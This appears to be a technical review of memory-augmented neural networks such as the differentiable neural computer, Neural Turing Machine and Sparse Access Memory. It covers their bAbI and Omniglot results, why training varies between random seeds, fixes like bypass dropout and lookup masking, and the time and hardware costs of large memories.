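Graves and colleagues claimed that the network "learned to make a plan" for the puzzle. To test this, they took 800 episodes and found the memory locations that the network read when it was told which goal to carry out. They averaged what those locations had held just after the network wrote the goal, up to about 60 time steps before it could move. From this average, a simple classifier predicted the network's first move correctly 89% of the time, compared with 17% for predictions based only on how often the network made each move.

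So the memory contained a great deal of information about the first move well before the network made it. The network may have already chosen the move and stored that decision. But it could also see the board while it received the goals, so it may instead have stored facts about the board and the goal from which the classifier could compute the move. This is less likely because the classifier was linear and the right move depends on the board and the goal together. Altering the stored vector to see whether the move changed would be a more direct test, but the paper reports no such test.

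### Whether the tasks need a writable memory

The bAbI results are the clearest evidence against the claim that such tasks are "inaccessible" to networks without read-write memory. The end-to-end memory network passed 14 of the 20 tasks, even though it never revises what it has stored.

The LSTM was the only baseline on the graphs and the block puzzle, so these experiments test whether external memory helps, but not whether it needs to be writable. A map should suit a read-only memory well, because each connection arrives complete, fits in one location and never changes. A memory network with seven hops could in principle follow a seven-step route by looking up one connection per hop. Graves and colleagues did not test whether training would find that solution.

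The LSTM's failure is strong evidence that it learns these tasks badly, especially after such a long search for good settings, but it can't show that no network without external memory could learn them. In DeepMind's own account of the work, Wayne and Graves were careful to limit the point to the conventional networks "in our comparisons". They wrote that these networks either could not store the information or could not learn to reason in a way that carried over to new examples.

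The format of the graph tasks also made them easier. The map was already split into separate connections with consistent names, and the network received each connection in a single time step, so it could store each one in a single location. The curriculum mattered even more. Graves and colleagues found it essential for every experiment except bAbI, so external memory was not enough for the network to learn the harder tasks. The LSTM had the same format and curriculum, so neither explains why it did worse, but both make the scores weaker evidence of how the network would handle less tidy data. The bAbI stories came as plain words, though with a tiny vocabulary.

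### Jaeger's commentary and other reactions

In *Deep neural reasoning*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, Jaeger (2016) connected the work to the question of how the brain, a purely physical network of neurons, can solve highly abstract reasoning problems. According to the commentary's summary, the brain's mechanisms are only partly understood, and the artificial network is a source of "valuable insight" into them.

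Jaeger was willing to call what the network did "rational reasoning", since the tasks involve planning and recombining chunks of information. ITPro's *Google DeepMind just learned to read the London Underground map through memory* repeated these remarks, which Jaeger made to *The Guardian*. But Jaeger told IEEE Spectrum that the design was a "passing snapshot" in a rapid evolution of such systems, and one of dozens.

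Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, called the progress "remarkable" in Scientific American's *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground*. According to the same article, the method had been shown to work only on artificial problems, and solving them would not be impressive for a program written to do so. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Engelking that symbolic learning algorithms, which learn explicit rules, already did such tasks much better, and that adding memory to methods other than neural networks was trivial.

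Domingos was right about performance, since a standard shortest-path algorithm would score 100% where the network scored 55.3%. But a programmer has to write that algorithm. The experiments tested whether a network could learn a procedure from examples, and it could for traversal. Graves and colleagues described the tasks as small. No memory had more than 512 locations, and the researchers expected real data to require thousands or millions.

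### Learning a character from one example

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) used external memory to work on one-shot learning, the problem of recognising a new category after a single example. A neural network normally needs many examples of a category, because each one changes the weights only slightly. Their paper, *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, is the published version of *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*.

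"Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks" used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network trained on 1,200 characters and was tested on the other 423. In each episode, it received 50 drawings of five characters, one at a time, and had to predict each drawing's label. The correct label arrived only with the next drawing, so the network had to remember each drawing until its label came and then store the two together.

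The labels changed at random between episodes, so a character labelled 3 in one episode might be labelled 5 in another. Learning the labels in the weights was therefore no use, but the network could instead learn a general method of storing each drawing with its label and looking up similar drawings later. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The weights change slowly over 100,000 training episodes, while the memory stores the current episode's labels at once.

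The network was a Neural Turing Machine with a new rule for choosing where to write. The order of the drawings carries no useful information, so Santoro and colleagues dropped the shifts between neighbouring locations. The head writes either to the least-used location or to the one it has just read:

w(i) = α q(i) + (1 − α) l(i)

Here q(i) is the previous read weight of location i, l(i) is 1 for the least-used locations and 0 for the others, and α is a trained gate between 0 and 1. Writing to the location just read lets the network update what it knows about a character, and writing to a little-used one preserves recent records. The system measures usage by

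u(i) ← 0.99 u(i) + q(i) + w(i)

where q and w are now the current read and write weights. Reading or writing raises a location's usage, which then fades by 1% per step. A location that the network used once keeps about 61% of that usage 50 steps later. Unlike the differentiable neural computer, the network never has to decide to free anything, but it may lose an item that it hasn't needed for a long time.

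The percentages below show how often the network labelled the test characters correctly, with five characters per episode. "Second" means the second drawing of a character in an episode, when the network had seen one labelled example of that character.

| | First | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-augmented network | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 24.4% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
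| People | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Both the network and the people did better than that even on the first drawing of a character, probably because they could tell it matched no earlier drawing and avoid the labels already used.

The comparison with people is loose, and Santoro and colleagues call it informal. Nine people each did one practice run and two scored runs. They could not take notes or look back, so the task tested their memory for arbitrary pairings as well as their ability to recognise characters. The network had already trained on this exact task 100,000 times. The results support the conclusion that the network learned the labels of new characters quickly, but not that it learned more efficiently than a person.

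A harder version used up to 15 characters per episode and labels of five letters, such as "ecdba", with 3,125 possibilities.

| Method | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, new write rule, LSTM controller | 62.6% | 95.3% |
| Memory, original write rule, LSTM controller | 35.4% | 88.4% |
| Memory, new write rule, feedforward controller | 12.8% | 43.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 32.7% | 60.0% |
| LSTM alone | 2.2% | 12.7% |

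The new write rule helped most after a single example. The feedforward controller did badly, perhaps because it has no state to hold a drawing until the label arrives. The labels caused part of the LSTM's difficulty. Even with five characters per episode, changing to five-letter labels cut the LSTM's accuracy on the second drawing from 49.5% to 9.0%, while the memory-augmented network's fell from 82.8% to 69.5%.

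The nearest-neighbour method stores every example and copies the label of the most similar one. Its storage was unlimited, so its lower score suggests that the network gained from learning what to compare as well as from storing examples. But this version compared drawings by features that another network had learned for reconstructing images, which may not be good for telling characters apart. Reviewers for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the paper didn't compare the network with any existing one-shot method, and one thought that the specialised write rule might be the main reason for the results. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) soon offered a simpler alternative, which compares a new example with all the labelled ones and doesn't have to learn where to write.

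Santoro and colleagues also trained a network on episodes with increasing numbers of characters, up to 25, and tested it on episodes with as many as 100. Its accuracy declined gradually. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* later reported fewer errors at 100 characters with a network that accesses only a few memory locations at a time.

In all these tests, the researchers cleared the memory between episodes. When they left the old contents in place, the memory still held drawings whose labels no longer applied. With five characters per episode, the network then learned much more slowly and less reliably. With ten characters and 75 drawings per episode, it did about as well as with a cleared memory, and Santoro and colleagues could not explain the difference.

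## Why these networks are hard to train reliably

The differentiable neural computer's 3.8% error on bAbI came from the best of 20 training runs. Runs with the same settings differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. The average error was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the runs failed an average of 11.2 of bAbI's 20 tasks. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) quotes these averages from DeepMind's paper and investigates why the runs differ so much.

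| bAbI task | Error, best run | Average error (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 0.0% | 9.0% ± 12.6 |
| Two supporting facts | 0.4% | 39.2% ± 20.5 |
| Three supporting facts | 1.8% | 39.6% ± 16.4 |
| Deduction | 0.0% | 27.2% ± 20.1 |
| Route finding | 3.9% | 64.6% ± 37.4 |
| All 20 tasks | 3.8% | 16.7% ± 7.6 |

On questions that need only one fact, the standard deviation of errors across runs is larger than the average. This happens when most runs make few errors and some make many.

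Luck could account for the whole gap between the average run and the best one. If the errors followed a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would typically have an error of about 2.5%. But the settings may also have contributed, because Graves and colleagues kept both the settings with the lowest average error and the settings that produced the best single network, and these differed for the differentiable neural computer.

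Which of two models looks better can depend on whether their best runs or their averages are compared. When a recurrent entity network learned all 20 tasks together, its best run had an error of 7.4%, about twice that of the best differentiable neural computer. But its average error was 9.7%, far lower than the differentiable neural computer's 16.7%.

A researcher needs a lot of computing power to train 20 networks and keep the best. Hsin, a Stanford student who reproduced the design in *Implementation and Optimization of Differentiable Neural Computers*, trained it for over 15 hours without completing one pass through the bAbI training data. Hsin then trained on six of the shorter tasks. The network beat an LSTM on all of them but fell below DeepMind's typical range on five. Hsin blamed the short training, but with so few runs, an unlucky random seed is also a possible cause.

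Unreliable training was a known problem before the differentiable neural computer appeared. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (Zhang, Yu and Zhou, 2015) reported that some runs of the Neural Turing Machine never learned their task, and that larger memories made this worse. The researchers ran each network at least five times and published the learning curve they saw most often. They suspected that the memory's contents changed too abruptly, so they added a second memory that kept a running blend of the first. This reduced the sudden jumps in error, but they did not report how many runs succeeded.

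### Invalid numbers and the starting memory

Some training runs fail because of numerical errors. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and any calculation that uses NaN also gives NaN. A single NaN can therefore spread to all of a network's weights and end the run.

Cosine similarity divides by the length of the stored vector, which is zero if the memory starts out full of zeros. Hsin solved this problem by adding 0.00000001 to the denominator. Hsin also recorded gradients with a magnitude above 2,000 while training the network to copy just three vectors. Capping the gradients helped, but the error still jumped occasionally on longer sequences.

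The Neural Turing Machine's sharpening step can also produce invalid values. If a head spreads its weighting evenly over 128 locations, each location has a weight of 0.0078. A sharpening exponent of 22 reduces each weight to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the head divides zero by zero when it normalizes the weights.

Collier and Beel prevented this by limiting the controller's outputs to between −20 and 20, which also limits the exponent. Faria and Candido Junior call that range arbitrary and do the calculation with logarithms instead. In the example, the logarithm of each weight is −4.85. Multiplying it by 22 gives −106.7, which a computer can store. The network then rescales the weights before converting them back.

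DeepMind did not publish code for the Neural Turing Machine, so other programmers wrote their own. Collier and Beel found seven public versions. Three had reports of gradients becoming NaN, and others learned slowly or came without figures for speed. Five versions filled the memory with random numbers at the start of an episode, one with a small constant, and one with values learned in training.

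Collier and Beel compared these three ways of filling the memory on three tasks, with ten training runs per method on each task. The table shows how many times faster the network learned when every entry started at 0.000001.

| Task | Compared with learned values | Compared with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 | Random start did not learn in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 | 1.35 |
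| Associative recall | 1.15 | 5.3 |

Starting with random values in memory, the most common choice, was the slowest on two of the three tasks. This is probably because random contents resemble some keys more than others, so early lookups read mostly from arbitrary locations and return noise. If every location starts with the same constant, they all look alike and a read returns almost nothing. Learned starting values avoid the noise but add 2,560 parameters for a memory of 128 locations with 20 numbers each, and more for a larger memory.

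The heads also need a starting position. Two write heads that move only by shifting will write to the same locations if they start at the same one and make the same shifts. Collier and Beel let the network learn where each head starts, while Faria and Candido Junior start every head at the first location.

With the constant start, Collier and Beel's network learned all three tasks about as fast as the best published results. It was nearly as fast as DeepMind's code for the differentiable neural computer, which learned copying 1.2 times faster and associative recall at the same speed. These comparisons use the median of ten runs, so four runs could have failed without changing the results much. Still, they suggest that a careful implementation usually works on simple tasks, so arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain the results on bAbI.

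### Controllers that ignore their memory

Franke and colleagues trained several differentiable neural computers on individual bAbI tasks, changing only the seed. Some learned to answer new questions and others did not. To find out why, they examined how the network produces its output:

y = A h + B r + b

Here h is the controller's output, r contains the vectors the heads have just read, A and B are matrices of trained weights, and b is a vector of constants. The term A h is a bypass that lets the controller affect the answer without using the memory.

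Franke and colleagues measured the memory's influence by calculating the answer from the memory's term alone and comparing it with the full network's answer. The memory had a strong influence in successful runs but almost none in failed runs, even when the network had learned to answer its training questions. The test misses some of the memory's effect, because the controller also receives the vectors read at the previous step.

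They argue that the bypass gives the controller a quick way to reduce the error on its own. The memory returns mostly noise early in training, so the controller may learn to ignore it. This could reinforce itself, because the error signal that trains the memory passes through B. If training shrinks B to keep out the noise, the memory receives a weaker signal and improves more slowly.

Other designs have had similar problems. Gulcehre and colleagues had to add a penalty to make their Dynamic Neural Turing Machine use its writable contents. *Do You Remember?* (2026) reported that, in a system that stores both images and text, the training signal reached the memory's parameters only weakly.

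To make the network use its memory sooner, Franke and colleagues introduced bypass dropout. During training, it sets a random 10% of the controller's outputs to zero on the bypass, the path that carries them directly to the answer. It doesn't affect the controller's instructions to the memory, and the bypass works normally after training.

They also normalised the signals inside the controller and the signals it sends to the memory:

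x′ = g (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + b

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the numbers in the vector x, and g and b are trained. One likely benefit is that the gates stay adjustable. A gate that receives a signal of 8 has a value of 0.9997, and small changes to the signal barely affect it. At a signal of 1.5, the gate has a value of 0.82 and responds several hundred times as strongly to the same small change.

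Finally, they removed the temporal link matrix, because the network answered bAbI questions almost entirely by content lookup. The table shows the average bAbI error over five runs of each version. The figures for the original network come from DeepMind.

| Version | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| Without temporal links | 17.6% | 1.6 |
| Without links, with normalisation | 13.6% | 3.3 |
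| Without links, with bypass dropout | 9.7% | 2.9 |
| Without links, with both | 6.3% | 2.7 |
| Same, with a second controller reading backwards | 3.2% | 0.5 |

Bypass dropout reduced the error more than any other single change to the training. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the original correlation, because the researchers deliberately weakened the bypass and the results improved. The network's gates also became easier to interpret. In a sample story, the write gate kept articles and prepositions out of memory, and the memory had the most influence when the network had to answer.

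With both changes, the average error on questions that need two facts fell from 39.2% to 0.8%. Route finding remained unreliable, with an average error of 43.3% and a standard deviation of 36.7, so some seeds must still have done far better than others. Only the second controller cut that average to zero. It reads the story backward, so the network already has information about the question when it stores the facts. This makes the task easier as well as the training more reliable, but it requires having the whole story in advance.

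Removing the links also reduced hardware memory use by 30% to 70% and computing time by 10% to 50%, depending on the settings. The original network needed more than twice as much hardware memory as an LSTM during training and took four times as long per example. In the bAbI configuration, the link mechanism accounted for half of the hardware memory.

### The guessing shortcut in task 16

None of these changes helped with bAbI's task 16, in which the network has to infer an animal's colour from another animal of the same species. The original network had an average error of 53.6% and the version with two controllers 52.6%. The standard deviations were below 2 points, so almost every training run got stuck at about the same error.

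Franke and colleagues traced this to the training data. The stories use only four colours, and the right answer is often a colour that appears several times. A network can therefore do fairly well by counting colours without working out which animal has which. In the 9,000 training stories, this method gives:

- the right answer in 3,449 stories, where the correct colour appears most often
- an even chance in 1,370, where it ties with another colour
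- little help in 4,181, where it appears only once

Franke and colleagues assume a one-in-four chance of guessing right in the last group, which makes the method correct about 58% of the time overall. If the more frequent colour were always wrong in those stories, the method would be correct only 46% of the time. The trained networks scored 46% to 48%, so they probably chose the more frequent colour even when it was wrong.

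Counting colours is a local optimum, a solution that every small change to the weights makes worse, so gradient descent tends to stay there. Task 16 accounts for nearly three-quarters of the error in DeepMind's best run, which averaged 1.1% error on the other 19 tasks.

To remove the shortcut, Franke and colleagues wrote stories in which every colour and every animal was different. They trained the two-controller network on these stories and the other 19 tasks, then continued training on the original data. The error on task 16 fell to zero, the average over all tasks fell to 0.4%, and every run passed all 20 tasks. Errors on some other tasks also fell, including the error on relative position, which dropped from 4.8% to 1.5%. But the researchers had to find the flaw in the data themselves, which is much harder with data that doesn't come from a simple program.

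### A test on news articles

Franke and colleagues also tried their network on CNN articles. Each question was a short summary of an article with one name missing, which the network had to supply. Codes replaced all the names, so the network could not rely on general knowledge. The articles averaged 775 words, and the training set had about 380,000 questions.

The network with one controller was right 69.0% of the time and the one with two controllers 69.8%. Among specialised reading systems, an LSTM scored 57.0%, an early attention-based reader 63.0% and the best 77.9%. Franke and colleagues used no features designed for the task and did not tune the settings, so a mid-range score is respectable. They did not give an accuracy for the original differentiable neural computer, so it is unclear how much their changes helped on real text. The changes did speed up training, from up to 35 hours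 per pass through the data for the original to 14 hours for the network with one controller.

### Lookups that compare too much

Even a controller that uses its memory can fail to retrieve the right item. Csordás and Schmidhuber found that the differentiable neural computer's formulas often cause this failure.

Content lookup compares the key with everything in a location, including the data that the network is trying to retrieve. Suppose each location holds 16 numbers, one for a tag and 15 for data. In one location, the tag and all the data are 1. In the other 63, the tag is 0. To find the tagged location, the controller produces a key with a 1 for the tag and 0 everywhere else. The key has a length of 1 and the tagged location a length of √16, or 4, so their cosine similarity is only 0.25. The similarity of every other location is 0. With a key strength of 10, the weight of the tagged location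 is

w = exp(2.5) / (exp(2.5) + 63) = 0.16

The network's key contains exactly the right tag, yet 84% of what it reads comes from other locations. A key strength of 35 would raise the correct location's weight to 99%, but the strength needed depends on the data stored there, which the network doesn't have when it sets the strength. If the data were 2s instead of 1s, the similarity would fall to 0.13, and the weight at a key strength of 10 would fall to about 5%. A wrong location can even receive more weight than the correct one. For example, a location with a tag of 0.5 and data of 0.1 would have a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the correct location.

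Csordás and Schmidhuber's solution is a mask, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the controller produces with each key. The system multiplies both the key and the stored contents by the mask before comparing them. If the mask is 1 for the tag and 0 for the data, the tagged location has a similarity of 1 and gets 99.7% of the weight.

In practice, they kept every mask value above 0.1, because a value near zero also blocks the gradient and slows learning. With a mask value of 0.1 on the data, the tagged location still gets 99.4% of the attention.

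Key-value memory networks also separate what a query matches from what it returns, but their designers fix the division in advance, whereas a mask can change at every step. Csordás and Schmidhuber tested this by giving a network pairs of vectors and asking it to recall the second vector in each pair from the first, then the first from the second. When the direction of recall reversed, the network switched its mask to nearly the opposite parts of each memory location.

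### Freed locations and blurred links

Lookups can also go wrong because freed locations keep their contents. Suppose a network copies several sequences in turn and puts the same tag at the start of each. After it copies one sequence and frees the locations that held it, the old tag is still in memory. When the network looks up the start of the next sequence, both tags match equally well, and it reads an average of the two locations.

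Csordás and Schmidhuber therefore multiply the contents of each location by ψ, the same retention value that lowers its usage. A location that the network frees completely has a ψ of 0 and loses its contents.

This works less well when the network frees a location only partly. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so contents reduced to a tenth of their size match a key just as well as before. They stop matching only when they are so small that the constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero outweighs them. Csordás and Schmidhuber note that the free gates of trained networks tend to be almost 1, which makes ψ very small for a location that a head has read sharply.

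The temporal links have a different weakness, which is noise. Each write that touches several locations adds some to the link matrix, and following a chain of links compounds it. If each step sends 90% of the weight to the right location and the rest is lost, only about 35% is left after ten steps. The Neural Turing Machine had a sharpening step to counter this spread, but the differentiable neural computer does not.

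Csordás and Schmidhuber brought back sharpening and applied it to the forward and backward weightings. The noise stays in the link matrix but builds up more slowly along the chain.

In one test, networks with 16 memory locations were trained to copy between 2 and 14 sequences in turn. The original network could not solve the task, but one that wiped freed locations and sharpened its links solved it perfectly. Without sharpening, the network relied on content lookup and hardly used its links, but with sharpening it followed them in every sequence.

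### Which fixes help on which tasks

Csordás and Schmidhuber first trained an unmodified differentiable neural computer on bAbI and got an average error of 16.9%, close to DeepMind's 16.7%. Their setup added three blank time steps before each answer and represented words differently. The similar result despite these differences suggests that the poor average comes from the design rather than from one laboratory's code.

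| Changes to the network | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 5.2 |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| Masking, wiping and sharpening | 11.0% | 3.8 |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% | 1.9 |
| Masking and wiping | 9.5% | 1.6 |

Csordás and Schmidhuber concluded that masking and wiping helped in every experiment, while sharpening helped on some tasks and not others. The evidence is strongest for masking. All three versions that used it did much better on bAbI, and it sped up learning on associative recall, although it made little difference to repeated copying. The evidence for wiping is less clear on bAbI, where adding it to a network that already had masking and sharpening changed the error from 10.5% to 11.0%, well within the variation between runs.

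Sharpening helped with repeated copying, where the network has to follow a list in order, but it slowed learning on associative recall and slightly raised the error on bAbI, where the next relevant fact in a story is rarely the next one written. That also explains why Franke and colleagues could remove the links with little loss in performance, though doing so would hurt a network that has to copy sequences.

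Neither Franke and colleagues nor Csordás and Schmidhuber made route finding reliable in a network that reads the story only once, from start to finish. With masking and wiping, the average error was still 40.7% (standard deviation 34.9), close to the 43.3% that Franke and colleagues reported before adding a second controller. Csordás and Schmidhuber thought their changes would be compatible with bypass dropout and normalisation but did not test the combination. Another variant, which accesses only a few memory locations at a time, had an average bAbI error of 6.4%.

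### Variation between seeds in recent work

These networks still have a reputation for being hard to train. *Hebbian Memory-Augmented Recurrent Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of training the Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer to the complexity of learning to control a memory. Faria and Candido Junior removed the numerical failures from the Neural Turing Machine and trained it with ten random seeds on each of six synthetic tasks, but only 35% of the runs were perfect on inputs longer than those in training.

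Networks without an external memory can depend just as heavily on the random seed. One example is the Neural GPU, a network that learns to add and multiply binary numbers. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), earlier researchers found that only a few seeds and settings produced a version that could handle 2,000 digits.

Keeping the best of many runs may not solve the problem either. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) reports three runs of a recurrent network that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy was 98.6%, 99.7% and 100% on sequences of length 40, the longest in training, but 53%, 19% and 20%, in the same order, at length 160. Choosing the run with the highest score at length 40 would have rejected the one that did best at length 160.

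## What large memories cost in time and hardware

Training a network 20 times and keeping the best run is practical only if each run needs little time and hardware, and larger memories need more of both. Memories much larger than those DeepMind used in 2016 are hard to use because the network accesses every location at every step, training stores a record of the memory for every step, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

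### How the costs grow

A memory of a million locations with 32 numbers each holds 32 million numbers. For each content lookup, a head multiplies every number by an entry of its key. A write then recalculates every number, even in locations where the weight is almost zero. The work per step is therefore proportional to the number of locations, N, and the work for a sequence of T steps is proportional to N × T.

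Training requires extra storage. A read returns the sum of w(i) M(i), so the effect of a small change in w(i) depends on what location i held at that moment. Later writes have changed the contents by the time backpropagation reaches that step. A simple implementation therefore keeps a copy of the whole memory for each step, which takes space that is also proportional to N × T. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* reports that a Neural Turing Machine trained on 100 steps needed about 30 MiB of hardware memory with 64 locations and 29 GiB with 64,000. At four bytes per number, 100 copies of the larger memory would take only about 0.8 GB, so most of the 29 GiB must have held intermediate results, many of them as large as the memory itself.

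The number of memory locations (N) and the number of time steps (T) often grow together. Copying a sequence twice as long takes twice as many steps and twice as many locations, so computation and storage both quadruple.

The differentiable neural computer's temporal link matrix grows faster than the memory itself, because it has an entry for every pair of locations. At 100,000 locations it has ten billion entries, or about 40 GB at four bytes each, while the memory takes up about 13 MB. Backpropagation would need a copy of the matrix from every step. Graves and colleagues proposed an approximation whose storage grows in proportion to N, the number of locations, and whose computation grows in proportion to N log N. Franke and colleagues found that the full matrix is a burden even in small networks. *Neural Attention Memory* (2023) cites such additions as a reason researchers consider these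 networks impractical outside algorithmic tasks.

The network must finish each of its T steps before starting the next, regardless of memory size, so extra processors can share the work within a step but can't run several steps at once. Faria and Candido Junior timed a Neural Turing Machine with 512 memory locations on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. It took 0.08 seconds to process 1,024 steps and 5.2 seconds to process 65,536, or about 80 millionths of a second per step in both cases.

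### Sparse Access Memory

Jack Rae, Jonathan Hunt and colleagues at DeepMind designed Sparse Access Memory in 2016 to remove the first two costs. It resembles a Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM controller, but each head reads and writes only a few locations.

To read, the head finds the K locations most similar to its key, where K is usually 4 or 8, and returns a weighted average of their vectors. Every other location gets a weight of zero. This is a compromise between soft and hard addressing. Training can still adjust the weights of the chosen locations smoothly, without the noisy estimates of REINFORCE, but no gradient reaches the other locations, even those that narrowly missed selection.

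Comparing the key with every location to find the best K would take the time that the design is meant to save. The network therefore keeps an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds similar vectors quickly but sometimes misses one. Rae and colleagues used two kinds of index. A k-d tree splits the stored vectors into two groups according to one of their entries, then splits each group again, so about 20 rounds of splitting separate a million vectors. Locality-sensitive hashing puts similar vectors into the same bucket, and the search looks only in the bucket that matches the key. The network updates the index after every write and rebuilds it after every N insertions, because a tree becomes lopsided as its contents change. The index has no trained parts, and no gradient passes through it.

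The head writes to the locations it has just read, to the least recently used location, or to a mixture of the two, as in Santoro and colleagues' network for handwritten characters. An extra gate lets the network skip a write. The system clears the least recently used location before writing to it, but adds to the locations just read without clearing them. At most K + 1 locations change per head.

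To find the least recently used location without sorting, the system keeps all locations in a ring ordered by when a head last gave them a weight above 0.005. Each access moves a location to the back, and the location at the front is reused next. This takes the same time for any size of memory.

Each step changes only a few memory locations, so the system keeps a single copy of the memory, records only the changes, and undoes them in reverse order during the backward pass. Suppose step 1 changes location 5 from A to B, step 2 changes location 9 from C to D, and step 3 changes location 5 from B to E. The system first puts B back in location 5 and calculates the gradients that depend on the memory before step 3. It then does the same for step 2 by putting C back in location 9, and for step 1 by putting A back in location 5, which returns the memory to its original state.

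The table compares how the costs grow, leaving out constant factors.

| Design | Work per sequence | Storage for training | Steps that must run in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | N × T | N × T | T |
| Differentiable neural computer, full link matrix | N² × T | N² × T | T |
| Sparse Access Memory | T × log N | N + T | T |

Rae and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass on a desktop computer. With a million memory locations, the Neural Turing Machine took 12 seconds and Sparse Access Memory took 7 milliseconds. Even without an index, when it searched every location exactly, the sparse network was over 100 times faster than the Neural Turing Machine. Adding a k-d tree as the index made it about 16 times faster again.

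With 64,000 locations and 100 steps, the sparse network used 7.8 MiB of hardware memory and the Neural Turing Machine used 29 GiB, about 3,700 times as much. The sparse network also needs 53 MiB to set up its memory and index. With that included, the Neural Turing Machine still used nearly 500 times as much.

### Whether the network still learns

Saving computation would be of little use if the approximation made training fail more often. Rae and colleagues compared the sparse network with the original Neural Turing Machine and with a dense version, which follows similar rules to the sparse network but accesses every memory location. They trained each with 30 random seeds on copying, associative recall and priority sort, using the learning rate that worked best for the dense version. The sparse network learned copying about as fast as the other two networks, and learned associative recall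 and priority sort faster.

They did not explain the improvement. One possible reason is that a sparse read keeps many poor matches from diluting the lookup, though this effect would be weak in these three tasks because their memories are small.

They then made the tasks longer, doubling the maximum difficulty whenever the average error fell below a threshold. Raising it by a fixed amount each time would have taken far longer, because every pass over a sequence of length T takes time proportional to T. The sparse networks had two million locations and the dense ones 64, so that they all used about the same amount of hardware memory. The sparse networks progressed further on all three tasks, and on associative recall they reached sequences of more than 4,000 steps, with backpropagation through every step. A network with 64 locations has little chance of storing thousands of items, so the experiment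 shows that sparse networks can handle harder tasks with the same amount of hardware memory, but it doesn't show that they learn better with the same number of locations.

After training on associative recall with sequences of length up to 10,000, the sparse network did much better than chance at 200,000, 20 times the longest training length. That is still a weaker result than the Neural Turing Machine's nearly perfect scores on lists slightly longer than those it was trained on.

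Rae and colleagues trained the networks on Omniglot episodes with up to about 130 characters and tested them on as many as 500 new ones, each shown ten times. With 100 characters, the dense networks got about 40% of the labels wrong and the sparse network about 20%. The researchers attributed the sparse network's lead to its larger memory. Even with 500 characters, where guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, all the networks did far better than chance. These results come from the best runs on a validation test, so they don't show how reliably the networks trained.

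### A sparse differentiable neural computer

Rae and colleagues applied the same approach to the differentiable neural computer. They replaced the link matrix with two sparse matrices, one for following links forward and one for following them backward, and kept at most eight links per location in each. With 100,000 locations, the two matrices have at most 1.6 million entries in total, instead of ten billion. They passed no gradients through the links. They also left out the free gates and the allocation formula, and had the network reuse the least recently used location instead, since a network with plenty of locations has less need to recycle them.

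With 2,048 locations, the sparse version was about 440 times faster than the dense version and used about 240 times less hardware memory. The comparison covered sequences of only ten steps and stopped at 2,048 locations because a larger dense version exceeded the computer's 32 GiB of memory.

They trained each network on all 20 bAbI tasks together, with 15 runs.

| Network | Error, best run | Tasks failed, best run | Average error (± standard deviation) |
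|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 2.9% | 1 | 6.4% ± 2.5 |
| Dense Access Memory | 3.3% | 2 | 8.7% ± 6.4 |
| Sparse Access Memory | 4.1% | 2 | 11.5% ± 5.9 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 5.2% | 4 | 12.8% ± 4.7 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 17.5% | 13 | 26.6% ± 3.7 |
| LSTM | 28.0% | 17 | 28.7% ± 0.5 |

The sparse differentiable neural computer halved the average error of the original, but sparsity may not be the reason. The second and third rows compare a dense and a sparse network that differ mainly in sparsity. The dense one did slightly better, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 15 runs. The simpler rule for choosing where to write is a more likely cause, since both of these networks use it and both had a lower average error than the original differentiable neural computer. Results still varied widely between seeds. On route finding,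 the sparse differentiable neural computer had an average error of 30.8% with a standard deviation of 24.2.

### Search on modern processors

All of these timings come from an Intel Xeon CPU, whereas researchers train most large networks on GPUs. A GPU is fast when it applies one operation to a long, continuous block of numbers, as in a dense lookup. A tree search is much less suited to a GPU, because the result of each comparison determines which address to read next.

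The speed advantage of sparse access would be much smaller on current hardware. The A100 that Faria and Candido Junior used can read about 1.5 trillion bytes per second, so it could read a million locations for all eight sequences in the 2016 speed test in under a millisecond. A full training pass would read them many times, but would probably still take far less than 12 seconds. Sparse access would still save storage. At a million locations, the dense network would need roughly 450 GiB for 100 steps, and the A100 has 80 GB.

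Other designs narrow the search differently. The tree in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* is part of the network, which learns whether to go left or right at each branch. *Hierarchical Memory Networks* (2016) groups the entries of a read-only memory by hashing, trees or clustering, then applies soft attention to the entries that a fast search returns. Both designs still have to access scattered locations in hardware memory.

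*Towards Enabling Distance-Based Memory Addressing* (Prasad, Balasubramonian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the vector databases that store text and images for AI systems. Indexes that compress the vectors lose accuracy. Those that link each vector to its neighbours take up 2 to 10 times the space of the data, and a search has to follow one pointer after another. Both kinds also have to be updated for new vectors, which reduces speed and accuracy. This is an occasional problem for a database, but a memory-augmented network may add or change vectors at every step.

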